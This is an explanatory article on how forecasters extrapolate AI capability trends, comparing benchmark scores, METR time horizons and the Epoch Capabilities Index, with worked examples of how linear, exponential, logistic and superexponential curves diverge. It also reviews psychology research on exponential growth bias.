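# How people extrapolate AI capability trends and which curves they assume

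## What is measured and which curves are fitted to it

To extrapolate AI capability, people collect performance results for models (trained AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-5) released over several years, plot them against release date and extend the line to a later date. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, lists this method alongside expert surveys, prediction markets and projections from trends in computing power.

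A forecast depends on the measure of capability and on the functional form, the type of equation the forecaster uses to relate that measure to time. The measure is usually a benchmark score, a time horizon or a capability index.

### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with an agreed way of marking the answers, and the score is usually the percentage that a model gets right. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that in practice the bottom of this scale is somewhat above 0% and the top somewhat below 100%. Random guessing earns 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, and errors in the benchmark can keep even an excellent model below 100%.

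A benchmark score stops separating good models from better ones near either end of its scale. Ho and colleagues note that GPT and GPT-2, two early OpenAI language models, would both get 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, although GPT-2 was much more capable. At the other end, OpenAI's later models o1 and o3 would probably both get near-perfect scores on WinoGrande, an older test of common sense. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that benchmarks usually take one to three years to saturate, meaning that the best models score close to the maximum. A single benchmark therefore provides only a short stretch of usable trend, and its curve has to flatten eventually, even if models keep improving.

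### The time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures their time horizon, which has no built-in maximum. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes a skilled human. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced this method.

The researchers assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. One of the shortest, picking the shell script from four file names, takes a person three seconds. Finding and fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and speeding up a program for testing trading strategies by writing custom code for graphics chips takes eight hours. The researchers timed skilled professionals on most of the tasks and used the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's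 length. They estimated the lengths of the rest. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and every attempt counted as a pass or a failure.

A logistic regression turns those passes and failures into a horizon. It assumes that the probability of success, p, falls with the logarithm of the human time, t, in this way:

p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and σ(0) is one half. When a task's length t equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and p is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other fitted number, β, sets how sharply the probability of success drops as tasks get longer.

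Suppose a model passes 80% of its attempts at 15-minute tasks, 50% at one-hour tasks and 20% at four-hour tasks. Its odds of success are 4 to 1, 1 to 1 and 1 to 4. Each fourfold increase in task length divides the odds by four, so β = 1, and the odds are even at 60 minutes, so h = 60. The formula becomes p = 1/(1 + t/60), which gives 1/9, or about 11%, for an eight-hour task. Real results never fit the curve exactly, so the regression finds the values of β and h that make the observed passes and failures most likely.

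The same two numbers also determine the horizon for any other success rate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the 80% horizon as h·(1/4)^(1/β), which is 15 minutes in the example. If β were 2, the 80% horizon would be 30 minutes and the 50% horizon would still be an hour. Kwa and colleagues found that real models' 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

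Because a single smooth curve is fitted to tasks of every length, failures on easy tasks affect the estimate for hard ones and can even raise it. When METR counted every failure by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, because the fitted curve became steeper.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that a horizon measures how long tasks take a human, not how long an AI system can work alone. AI agents are typically several times faster than humans on the tasks they complete. Success also varies among tasks of similar length, so a two-hour horizon does not mean a 50% chance of success on each two-hour task. GPT-5, which had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes, always passed roughly a third of the tasks that take humans 90 minutes to three hours, always failed another third,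 and had mixed results on the rest.

Time horizons have no upper limit, but any given set of tasks can only measure them up to a point. In May 2026 METR added a notice that its suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) have since tested models on new, harder tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR (2026) notes that the error bars have historically been about a factor of two in each direction. The unit itself is also disputed. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) finds that going from three minutes to 30 minutes is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

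### Capability indexes

A capability index is one score for general ability, estimated from many benchmarks. The best-known public one is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which grew out of the work of Ho and colleagues. It borrows item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = σ(α(C − D))

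Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. The function σ is the same one used for the time horizon. The main difference is that METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it takes a human, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from the AI scores, fitting all the Cs, Ds and αs together. A model that scores well on benchmarks where most others fail gets a high C.

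Epoch AI compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, both at 145.4 on the index. ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a steep slope of 0.21. A model at 140 should score 25% on it, one at 145 should score 48%, and one at 150 should score 72%. WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, has a slope of 0.08, and the same three models should score 39%, 49% and 59%. If models kept improving by five index points at a time, the next two ARC-AGI scores under the equation would be about 88% and 96%. The gain per step would shrink from about 24 percentage points to eight, so a benchmark score that flattens near the top is compatible with steady progress in capability.

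The ECI's scale is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets it by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Different anchors would move the zero point, so growth in the ECI can be meaningfully expressed in points per year but not in doublings. Epoch AI does not use release dates in the fit, so any trend over time is a finding rather than an assumption.

### The curves

Forecasters draw their charts with either a linear or a logarithmic vertical axis, and the same curve can look quite different on the two. Equal distances represent equal amounts on a linear axis (1, 2, 3 hours) and equal multiples on a logarithmic axis (1, 10, 100 hours). In the table, y is the measure, x is calendar time, and the other letters are constants.

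| Form | Equation | On a linear axis | On a logarithmic axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | y = a + bx | Straight line | Rises more and more slowly |
| Exponential | y = a·2^(x/d) | Steepens throughout | Straight line |
| Logistic | y = L/(1 + e^(−k(x − m))) | S-shape | Nearly straight, then bends over to a flat line at L |
| Hyperbolic (one kind of superexponential) | y = a/(X − x) | Low for a long time, then vertical at X | Bends upward, then vertical at X |
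| Piecewise exponential | y = a·2^(x/d₁) up to a break, then a new doubling time d₂ | Two joined curves | Two straight segments with a kink |

Linear growth adds the same amount every year. Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved roughly linearly on their original capability scale, by about 0.55 units a year, which is close to the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor every year. The constant d is the doubling time, and small changes in it make a large difference to yearly growth. Kwa and colleagues originally estimated that the time horizon doubles every 207 days, or grows about 3.4 times a year. Kinniment and colleagues report a doubling time of about 3.6 months, or growth of about ten times a year.

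A logistic curve, also called a sigmoid or S-curve, starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling, L. It is steepest at its inflection point, at time m, where it reaches half its ceiling. Its percentage growth rate falls in proportion to the share of the ceiling already reached. For example, when a time horizon reaches ten hours, its growth rate is 10% below its initial value if the ceiling is 100 hours, and 1% below if the ceiling is 1,000 hours. Those two cases are very hard to tell apart with noisy measurements. METR gives much the same reason for not fitting logistic curves to its time horizons. With data from only the early part of the curve, tiny differences lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

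(The logistic function has a separate job in the time-horizon formula, where it describes how one model's success falls with task length. That use implies nothing about whether horizons will level off over the years.)

Superexponential growth has a doubling time that shrinks. The hyperbolic curve is an extreme case, because each doubling takes half of the time left before the date X. A quantity eight years from X doubles after four years, again after two more, again after one, and passes every finite value by X. Growth can also become infinite in finite time when each doubling takes only 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes six months, infinitely many doublings fit into five years. Other superexponential curves steepen on a logarithmic axis but never become vertical. An infinite value makes no sense for a percentage score but is at least conceivable for a time horizon, and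 Kwa and colleagues remark that an artificial general intelligence could technically have an infinite time horizon.

A piecewise trend has two or more segments with different growth rates. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) fits a linear spline, which is a chain of joined straight lines, using only models that had set a new record. In *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer for policymakers, foxphilip interprets the time-horizon chart as two trends with a break in 2024, with the doubling time dropping from around seven months to around 3.5.

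It is hard to tell whether a trend has a break and, if so, where to put it. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* acknowledges that a method with a single breakpoint may miss the gradual build-up of real accelerations. A late break also leaves few data points to extrapolate from. Kwa and colleagues had low confidence in a separate 2024–2025 trend because it included only seven frontier models.

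### By eye, by regression, from theory

The simplest way to extrapolate is to look at a chart, or recall roughly how fast AI has been improving, and name a figure. Survey respondents who give a date for a milestone generally do this. They may have a curve in mind, but they don't write down an equation, so a reader has to infer the curve's shape from their answers.

Evaluators such as METR and Epoch AI fit curves statistically. Kwa and colleagues regressed the logarithm of the horizon on release date, which is the standard way to fit an exponential. METR also tried linear and hyperbolic curves on models released between 2019 and March 2025 and found that the exponential fit much better. The regression gave a fairly narrow 80% interval, about two years wide, for the arrival of a one-month horizon. That interval accounts for noise in the data but assumes the trend continues. Kwa and colleagues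 attributed most of their uncertainty to factors the interval leaves out, namely future changes in the trend and doubts about whether the tasks resemble real work.

Forecasting groups more often choose a curve from a theory of what drives progress. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast*, part of a widely read scenario of rapid AI development, gives the probabilities that two forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, assigned to different growth curves for the time horizon, before accounting for AI that automates AI research. Lifland put 45% on exponential growth, 45% on superexponential and 10% on subexponential, while Jurkovic put 50%, 40% and 10% on the same curves. They argue that growth could be superexponential because going from one-month to two-month tasks may take less progress than going from one-hour to two-hour tasks, since by the time AI can do month-long tasks, its ability to work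 over long stretches generalises easily.

Changing a model's assumptions can shift a forecast substantially without any new data. According to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), changes to the group's model shifted its median date for full coding automation by roughly three to five years, mainly because the group changed how it modeled AI speeding up AI research.

Staff at AI labs can do any of this with data that outsiders lack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports the company's own success rates by task length. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. Anthropic tracks test scores for every model it has built. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes a piecewise trend in these scores, with the slope about doubling around October 2025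 and the latest points including three internal models better than any released to the public. Rodriguez draws on METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders can check only part of the reasoning.

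## How far forecasts diverge when only the curve changes

Suppose the best AI system today has a time horizon of 5 hours, and the best one nine months ago had a horizon of 1 hour. Forecasters who accept both figures can still disagree widely about the horizon 13 months from now.

A straight line through the two readings adds 4 hours every nine months, so in 13 months it reaches 5 + 13 × 4/9, or about 11 hours. An exponential with a 7-month doubling time multiplies today's 5 hours by 2^(13/7), or 3.6, which gives about 18 hours. With a 4-month doubling time, the multiplier is 2^(13/4), or 9.5, which gives about 48 hours.

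A logistic curve needs a ceiling as well as a growth rate. This example assumes a ceiling of 20 hours and a current growth rate equivalent to doubling every 7 months. Today's horizon of 5 hours is a quarter of the ceiling, so the current growth rate is three quarters of the initial rate k. Setting 0.75k equal to (ln 2)/7 gives k = 0.132 per month. On a logistic curve, the ratio y/(L − y), the horizon divided by the room left above it, grows exponentially at rate k. It rises from 5/15 today to 1.85 after 13 months, which puts the horizon at about 13 hours.

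The table extends these curves to three and five years, and adds one whose doublings get shorter. All figures are in hours.

| Curve | Nine months ago | In 13 months | In 36 months | In 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 1.0 | 11 | 21 | 32 |
| Logistic, 20-hour ceiling | 1.8 | 13 | 19.5 | 20 |
| Exponential, 7-month doubling | 2.1 | 18 | 177 | 1,900 |
| First doubling 7 months, each next one 10% shorter | 2.3 | 19 | 578 | 1.8 million |
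| Exponential, 4-month doubling | 1.1 | 48 | 2,560 | 164,000 |

A working month is about 167 hours. After three years, the straight line predicts AI that can do less than three days of human work, the 7-month exponential about a month, and the 4-month exponential more than a year.

Not all of these curves pass through the earlier reading. The exponential that fits both readings exactly has a doubling time of 3.9 months, so the 4-month curve comes close, while the 7-month curve implies a horizon of 2.1 hours nine months ago instead of 1. A forecaster can still defend the 7-month curve, because error bars on a single horizon have usually been about a factor of two each way, and 7 months is close to the long-run doubling time that Kwa and colleagues found.

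### A curve that reaches infinity

In the fourth row of the table the first doubling takes 7 months, the second 6.3, the third 5.67, and so on. Call the total time for all the doublings S:

S = 7 + 7(0.9) + 7(0.9)² + 7(0.9)³ + …

Multiplying S by 0.9 gives the same series without its first term. So S − 0.9S = 7, and S = 7/0.1 = 70 months. Infinitely many doublings fit into 70 months, so the curve goes to infinity at that point.

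The first n doublings take 70(1 − 0.9^n) months. Solving for n gives the horizon after t months:

y = 5(1 − t/70)^(−6.58)

The exponent is ln 2/ln 0.9. At 13 months the accelerating curve gives 19.3 hours and the plain 7-month exponential gives 18.1, a 7% gap that no current measurement could detect. The accelerating curve is about three times higher at 36 months and about a thousand times higher at 60 months, when it reaches 1.8 million hours (roughly 900 years of full-time work), compared with 1,900 hours (less than one year) for the plain exponential.

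In general, if the first doubling takes D months and each later one is shorter by a fraction r, the curve becomes infinite after D/r months. With D = 7, that happens after 140 months if r is 5% and after 47 months if r is 15%. This change in r barely changes the near-term forecast but moves the final date by nearly eight years. Published models are similarly sensitive. METR notes that the equivalent parameter in the AI Futures Project's model can move the arrival of an automated coder anywhere between 2028 and 2050.

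Past data do little to narrow the range. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a statistical reanalysis of the time-horizon results, fitted a curve with a finite-time singularity. The estimated date of the singularity barely moved from the analyst's initial assumption.

Kwa and colleagues explain that a system could have an infinite horizon without being arbitrarily capable, as long as it could complete tasks at the stated success rate no matter how long they take humans.

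### Why early data cannot locate a ceiling

The 20-hour ceiling in the table was an assumption, and a forecaster could not have estimated it from early data.

In the example, logistic curves with different ceilings can all pass exactly through both readings, 1 hour and 5 hours. With a ceiling of 20 hours, the forecast for 13 months ahead is 17 hours. With a ceiling of 100 hours it is 36, with 1,000 hours it is 49, and with no ceiling it is 51. A third reading, halfway in time between the other two, would do little to distinguish the curves. The curve with the 20-hour ceiling puts that reading at 2.34 hours and the curve with no ceiling puts it at 2.24, a difference of six minutes. That is much smaller than the uncertainty in METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

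Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, give the general reason. They write S-shaped growth as

y′ = k · H(y) · y

where y′ is the speed of growth and H is a damping term that starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. On a logistic curve H = 1 − y/L. While y is small, H is close to 1 whatever the ceiling, so early data determine k well and L hardly at all. After the inflection point the situation reverses, and new data pin down L but say little about k.

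Even noiseless data may not reveal the ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues construct a family of curves in which H stays at exactly 1 until y reaches half the ceiling and only then begins to fall. Each curve is purely exponential up to that point, so a forecaster could not distinguish a ceiling of 20 hours from one of 2,000 even with infinitely many perfect measurements taken before the curves separate. Three perfect measurements determine a logistic curve, but only because its formula fixes how damping builds up. If the real process slows in some other way, the fitted ceiling depends on the assumed formula rather than the data.

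In *Forecasting s-curves is hard*, Crozier simulated noisy data from a known S-curve and refitted the curve as points were added. With more than 40 points, well into the steep middle stretch, the fit was still wrong. It settled on the right curve only once the data began to level off.

In a more favourable test, Sandberg and colleagues estimated the ceiling of a logistic curve from five noisy points before its inflection point. The true ceiling was 1. Over 500 repetitions, the average estimate was 0.88, or 1.04 when they supplied the true growth rate. Both averages are close to the true ceiling, but the analysis started by treating all ceilings between 0 and 2 as equally likely. That range is centred on the right answer, and an AI forecaster has no such range to start from.

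The errors also tend to be underestimates. Fits to early data usually put the inflection point close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the current level, which in the example would be 10 hours. For decades, forecasters have repeatedly predicted an imminent peak in world oil production. A logistic model published in July 2020 predicted a total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but the count had passed ten times that by the time Sandberg and colleagues wrote. They suggest treating a ceiling fitted before the inflection point as a lower bound, unless there is reason to think that damping will set in suddenly. A possible example in AI is a logistic fit to METR's data from early 2026, which *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* cites as predicting a slowdown too soon.

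Forecasting is much easier when the ceiling is known from some other source. A percentage score can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster only has to estimate when the curve will bend. Time horizons have no known ceiling. A forecaster who uses an exponential doesn't avoid this problem, but assumes that any ceiling is too far away to matter during the forecast period.

### One exponential, several growth rates

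Even forecasters who agree on an exponential curve can get different growth rates from the same data. The example could include a third model, released 23 months ago with a horizon of 15 minutes.

The first choice is which model to start the trend from. The last two models alone give a doubling time of 3.9 months and a forecast of 51 hours in 13 months' time. Adding one older model and running a standard regression on the logarithm of the horizon for all three gives 5.4 months and 22 hours, less than half the first forecast.

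Kwa and colleagues ran into this problem while designing their study. Fitting only models from 2024 gave a doubling time of about three months, while fitting models from 2023 to 2025 on the longer tasks gave 172 days. The team then wrote a set of very short tasks to include GPT-2 and other early models, and the full series from 2019 gave the published figure of 207 days. A longer series reduces the effect of noise, but if the pace has changed, the forecast still partly reflects the old pace.

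The second choice is whether to measure errors in hours or in logarithms of hours. Least-squares regression picks the curve with the smallest sum of squared errors. Suppose a curve runs 20% too low at all three models, missing by 3, 12 and 60 minutes. The squares are 9, 144 and 3,600, so the newest model accounts for 96% of the total. A regression on the raw scale will therefore fit the curve mostly to the newest model and give the oldest almost no weight. In logarithms the three misses are equal, so each model accounts for a third of the total.

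Fitting an exponential to the three horizons in hours gives a doubling time of 4.0 months and a forecast of about 49 hours. Fitting the same equation to the logarithms of those horizons gives the doubling time of 5.4 months and the forecast of 22 hours above, which is less than half as long.

The appropriate scale for the fit depends on the noise. Measuring errors in hours makes sense if every measurement is off by a similar number of hours, and measuring them in logarithms makes sense if every measurement is off by a similar percentage. METR's error bars are much closer to a similar percentage. In a fit that measured errors in hours, the models with the widest error bars in hours would dominate.

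The log scale also gives GPT-2's two-second horizon as much weight as the newest model's. METR argues that this does little harm because the horizons span several orders of magnitude, so the slope is much the same whether GPT-2 managed half a second or three seconds. Bias in the human completion times for the longest tasks would be more worrying. Most of these times are estimates, and if they are consistently too high or too low, METR could be misjudging how much progress sped up in 2025.

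### Why a closer fit may not predict better

Forecasters can't reliably choose between curves by how closely each one fits the data, because a more flexible curve nearly always fits more closely. A logistic curve with a ceiling far enough above the data is practically an exponential, so the best logistic fit can always match the best exponential fit, and it usually fits slightly better by bending towards the noise.

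With only three models, a curve with three adjustable constants can pass through every point. A quadratic fitted to the logarithms of 15 minutes, 1 hour and 5 hours has zero error, and its forecast for 13 months ahead is 138 hours, against 22 for the exponential. The extra constant also makes the forecast more sensitive to measurement error. If the newest model's true horizon was 2.5 hours instead of 5, which is within the usual error bars, the quadratic still fits perfectly, but its forecast drops by a factor of 14, from 138 hours to 10. The exponential's forecast drops from 22 hours to 9.

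Kwa and colleagues fitted an exponential, which has two constants, because they judged that a more flexible curve would probably overfit. They had only 12 frontier models, and the exponential already explained at least 96% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. METR later faced the same trade-off between flexibility and overfitting when estimating each system's horizon. Its predictions on groups of tasks left out of the fit were better when all systems shared one slope β than when each had its own.

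A fairer way to compare trend curves is to fit them to early data and score them on later data. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested eight forms this way, from a straight line to a hyperbola, adding one observation at a time and judging the forecasts mainly on the following six months. Extra constants sometimes improved the forecasts. On three of four capability measures, two separate lines, one for "reasoning" models (which work through a problem at length before answering) and one for the rest, predicted better than a single line. But several steepening curves did about as well, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. Six months is also too short to separate some curves. At that range, the example's exponential with a 7-month doubling time gives 9.06 hours, and the curve with a shrinking doubling time gives 9.02.

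### Level, rate and form

A forecast can go wrong because today's figure, the growth rate, or the form of the curve is wrong. These errors grow at different speeds. The next table gives the ratio of the highest to the lowest forecast in the example for each source of error. The first row uses an exponential with a 7-month doubling time, and both curves in the last row grow at about that pace today.

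| Source of doubt | Alternatives compared | 6 months | 13 months | 36 months | 60 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 2.5 or 10 hours today | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Rate | 7-month or 4-month doubling | 1.6 | 2.6 | 14 | 86 |
| Form | 20-hour ceiling or doublings that shrink by 10% | 1.1 | 1.5 | 30 | 91,000 |

For about the first year and a half, the largest source of uncertainty in the forecast is how good today's systems are. The growth rate is then the largest source until about 28 months, when the choice of curve begins to matter most. If the curve's ceiling is 1,000 hours instead of 20, the choice of curve matters more than the growth rate only after about 50 months. That point comes sooner if the forecaster knows the growth rate more precisely.

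The doubling time seems to be better known than the time horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran METR's analysis allowing for uncertainty in the human completion times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. For the exponential with a 7-month doubling time, a 10% change in doubling time puts the 13-month forecast between 16 and 21 hours, while a 2.3-fold shift in the horizons puts it between 8 and 42 hours.

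Over longer periods, an error in level matters much less than an error in rate. Kwa and colleagues calculated this for OpenAI's o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. If the horizon doubled every 218 days, it would reach one month 4.8 years after o1's release. Halving o1's starting horizon would delay that by 0.6 years, while a doubling time twice as long would delay it by another 4.8 years.

*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to METR's results: an exponential, two curves that can steepen, and one that levels off. All four fit about equally well. The exponential reaches a one-month horizon in September 2028 on average, with a 95% interval 14 months wide, and the quadratic, one of the steepening curves, reaches it ten months earlier. For a 125-year horizon, the exponential's average date is July 2032, with an interval 28 months wide, and the quadratic's is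 31 months earlier. The gap between the two curves is therefore smaller than the exponential's interval at one month but larger at 125 years. Both intervals are too narrow because the analysis treats the human task times as exact. The curve that levels off almost never reaches even a one-month horizon.

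## Experiments on how people continue a growing series

Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people extrapolate without an equation, first with short series of numbers and later with charts of epidemics. They have repeatedly found that people underestimate how far an exponentially growing quantity will rise, which is called exponential growth bias.

### Continuing a series of five numbers

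In the classic experiment, *Misperception of exponential growth* (1975), Wagenaar and Sagaria showed people a pollution index for five years in a row and asked what it would be five years later. A typical series from this line of research is 3, 7, 20, 55, 148. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so the tenth is about 22,000. According to Teichman and Zamir (2022), who review the research for lawyers, 90% of participants gave less than half the correct answer and two thirds gave less than a tenth of it. For the series above, a tenth of the correct answer is about 2,200, and someone who kept adding the last yearly increase of 93 would answer 613.

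People could go wrong here by misjudging how fast the series grows, or by judging the growth correctly but making a slip, such as giving the eighth number instead of the tenth. In some of the early experiments, participants estimated every year in turn instead of jumping straight to the last one, but this did not help. They multiplied by the same factor each year, as one should with an exponential, but the factor was too small. Wagenaar and his colleagues concluded that people apply the correct rule but misjudge the growth rate.

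Wagenaar and Timmers found that people forecast exponential growth less accurately when they saw more data points (*Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, 1978). They showed 128 psychology students at Leiden the same growth as three numbers (3, 20, 148), five numbers (3, 7, 20, 55, 148) or seven (3, 5, 10, 20, 39, 76, 148). Each student worked on four such series with different growth rates, mixed in with 12 filler problems, and had 20 seconds for each. Students who saw three numbers gave answers about three times as high as students who saw seven, which brought them closer to the correct values.

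Wagenaar and Timmers had predicted this because they thought people gauge growth from the first few gaps between neighbouring numbers, and those gaps shrink when the same rise comes in more steps. The first gap is 17 in the three-number version and 2 in the seven-number version. Gregory Jones, another psychologist, had predicted the opposite. He thought people fit the simplest polynomial (a curve built from powers of time, such as x² and x³) through all the points, and a polynomial through seven of these points climbs faster than one through three.

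The students' answers also barely changed with the growth rate. The correct answer was 55 times the last number shown in the slowest series and about 600 times in the fastest. In the equations that Wagenaar and Timmers fitted, the group shown three numbers multiplied the last one by four or five in every series, and the group shown seven multiplied it by just over two. Seeing fewer numbers led students to give larger answers, but didn't help them distinguish fast growth from very fast growth.

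In *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), Timmers and Wagenaar found that people made considerably smaller errors when the series fell than when it grew, in both tables and graphs. About a quarter of those who worked from numbers gave statistically correct answers. Taking reciprocals turns any growing quantity into a falling one, so a rising number of people per square kilometre becomes a falling number of square kilometres per person.

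### Putting a number on the bias

Wagenaar and Sagaria described the bias with a formula, which Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, set beside later ones in a common notation. If a quantity starts at κ and grows at a rate ρ per period, its true value after t periods is

κ(1 + ρ)^t

and the value that people expect is

ακ(1 + ρ)^(βt)

Here β is the fraction of the exponent that people take into account, and α is a general willingness to name large numbers. Someone with no bias has α = β = 1. In the early experiments α was 1 or a little more, and β was usually below 0.2.

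The series that ends in 148 grows by a factor of e (about 2.72) each year, so after five more years it reaches about 22,000 (148 × e⁵). A person with α = 1 and β = 0.2 uses only a fifth of that exponent, multiplies 148 by e^(0.2 × 5) = e, and expects 403, which is 55 times too low. The same person's ten-year forecast would be about 3,000 times too low. Because the error grows exponentially, a bias that does little harm to a forecast for next year can ruin one for the next decade.

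Having a low β is equivalent to overestimating the doubling time. To someone with β = 0.2, a quantity that doubles every seven months seems to double every 35 months. If a time horizon of 5 hours kept doubling every seven months, it would reach 177 hours in three years, but this person would expect 10.

Stango and Zinman (2009), in *Exponential growth bias and household finance*, fixed α at 1, so that β alone measures the bias. A household with a low β underestimates both what its savings will be worth and what its loans will cost. If it puts away $1,000 at 5% interest for 40 years, it will have $7,040, but with β = 0.5 it expects $2,650. Simple interest of $50 a year would give $3,000. Many people seem to reason in that way. *Misunderstanding Savings Growth* (2011), an article on retirement saving, reports that most participants in one experiment expected savings to grow linearly over 40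 years.

Levy and Tasoff, two economists, built the straight line into their own model. They treat what people expect as a weighted average of the exponential and the linear answer:

w · κ(1 + ρ)^t + (1 − w) · κ(1 + ρt)

A person with w = 1 is accurate, and a person with w = 0 sees only a straight line.

Schonger and Sele stress that these are "as-if" models, which predict people's answers without describing how people reach them. Psychologists argued about that process for years. In 1984, Jones argued that the wrong-exponent model was inappropriate and that an alternative fitted Gideon Keren's experimental results better. Keren (1984), in *Do not inflate exponentially the evidence for the polynomial model*, replied that the underestimation was well documented but the computation behind it remained unclear.

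Part of the error may have little to do with growth. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Crowd control*, asked 216 students to estimate a variety of large quantities, with no series to continue. The students also guessed low, with the logarithm of the median answer about 0.9 times the logarithm of the true value. By that rule, the median guess for a quantity of 22,000 would be about 8,100. Two thirds of Wagenaar and Sagaria's participants gave less than a tenth of the correct answer, so a general reluctance to name large numbers explains only some of their error. Timmons and McGowan (2024), who study pension saving, describe a further tendency to underestimate totals even when amounts simply add up.

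### Forecasting an epidemic

In March 2020, when exponential growth was in the news every day, several teams tested how well people understood it. In *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020) recruited 334 people in 43 countries through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Participants saw three weekly totals of COVID-19 cases from an unnamed country and predicted the totals for the next two weeks. The totals were real data from Germany, the United States, France and Spain. Participants could earn a bonus for predictions within 5% of the truth.

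In the early phase of the outbreaks, the true totals averaged 1,540 in the fourth week and 9,189 in the fifth, while the median predictions were 521 and 1,081. In a later phase, the true totals were 17,450 and 55,934, while the median predictions were 9,500 and 18,000. On a logarithmic scale, the median participant missed 42% of the growth in the first predicted week. This corresponds to a β of about 0.58, a much milder bias than in the experiments of the 1970s.

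These participants expected growth to speed up, but by far less than it did. In the early phase, the median participant predicted that the rise in the fifth week would be about twice the rise in the fourth, when it was actually about six times as large. On a straight line, the two rises would have been equal.

Banerjee and colleagues scored people's forecasts against what happened rather than against the curve that best fitted the three numbers people saw. If an outbreak sped up after the third week, even a perfect exponential extrapolation would have been too low. They also chose countries that the virus had already hit hard, and a low forecast would have looked better for an outbreak that died down.

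The researchers randomly showed some participants the three totals as plain numbers and others a graph of them. The plain numbers led to a smaller bias in both the early and the later phase. Wagenaar and his colleagues had also found that tables worked better than graphs.

People also misremember past growth. In *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020) asked Americans how many coronavirus cases there had been on each of the past five days. Participants guessed too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and on average they underestimated the growth over the period by 46%. A person who extrapolates from memory may therefore start from a trend that is too flat.

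### Growth rates, doubling times and dates

The wording of the question makes a large difference. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Schonger and Sele (2020) asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none of them in mathematics, science or engineering, about a country with 974 infections. They told the students to answer intuitively, without a calculator. Some students read that infections grew by 26% a day, and others that they doubled every three days, which is the same rate. Some estimated how many people would be infected after 30 days, and others how long it would take to reach a million. The students also answered a version with slower growth, described as 9% a day or a doubling every eight days.

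| Growth as stated | Question | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26% a day | Cases after 30 days | 999,253 | 15,000 | 90% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Cases after 30 days | 997,376 | 256,000 | 67% |
| 26% a day | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 42% |
| Doubles every 3 days | Days until 1 million | 30 | 30 | 21% |
| 9% a day | Cases after 30 days | 12,923 | 5,000 | 65% |
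| Doubles every 8 days | Cases after 30 days | 13,105 | 15,000 | 41% |
| 9% a day | Days until 1 million | 80 | 90 | 54% |
| Doubles every 8 days | Days until 1 million | 80 | 80 | 28% |

Students did worst when they had a percentage growth rate and had to estimate the number of cases, and best when they had a doubling time and had to estimate how long cases would take to reach a given number. The second calculation is fairly easy. If cases double every three days, going from a thousand to a million takes about ten doublings, or about 30 days.

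Asking for a length of time also makes errors look smaller. The median answer of 256,000 cases is too low by a factor of four, but that is only two doublings, or six days out of 30. This doesn't explain the whole improvement, because a change of units can't turn an underestimate into a correct answer. Among students who knew the doubling time, the share who underestimated growth fell from 67% to 21%.

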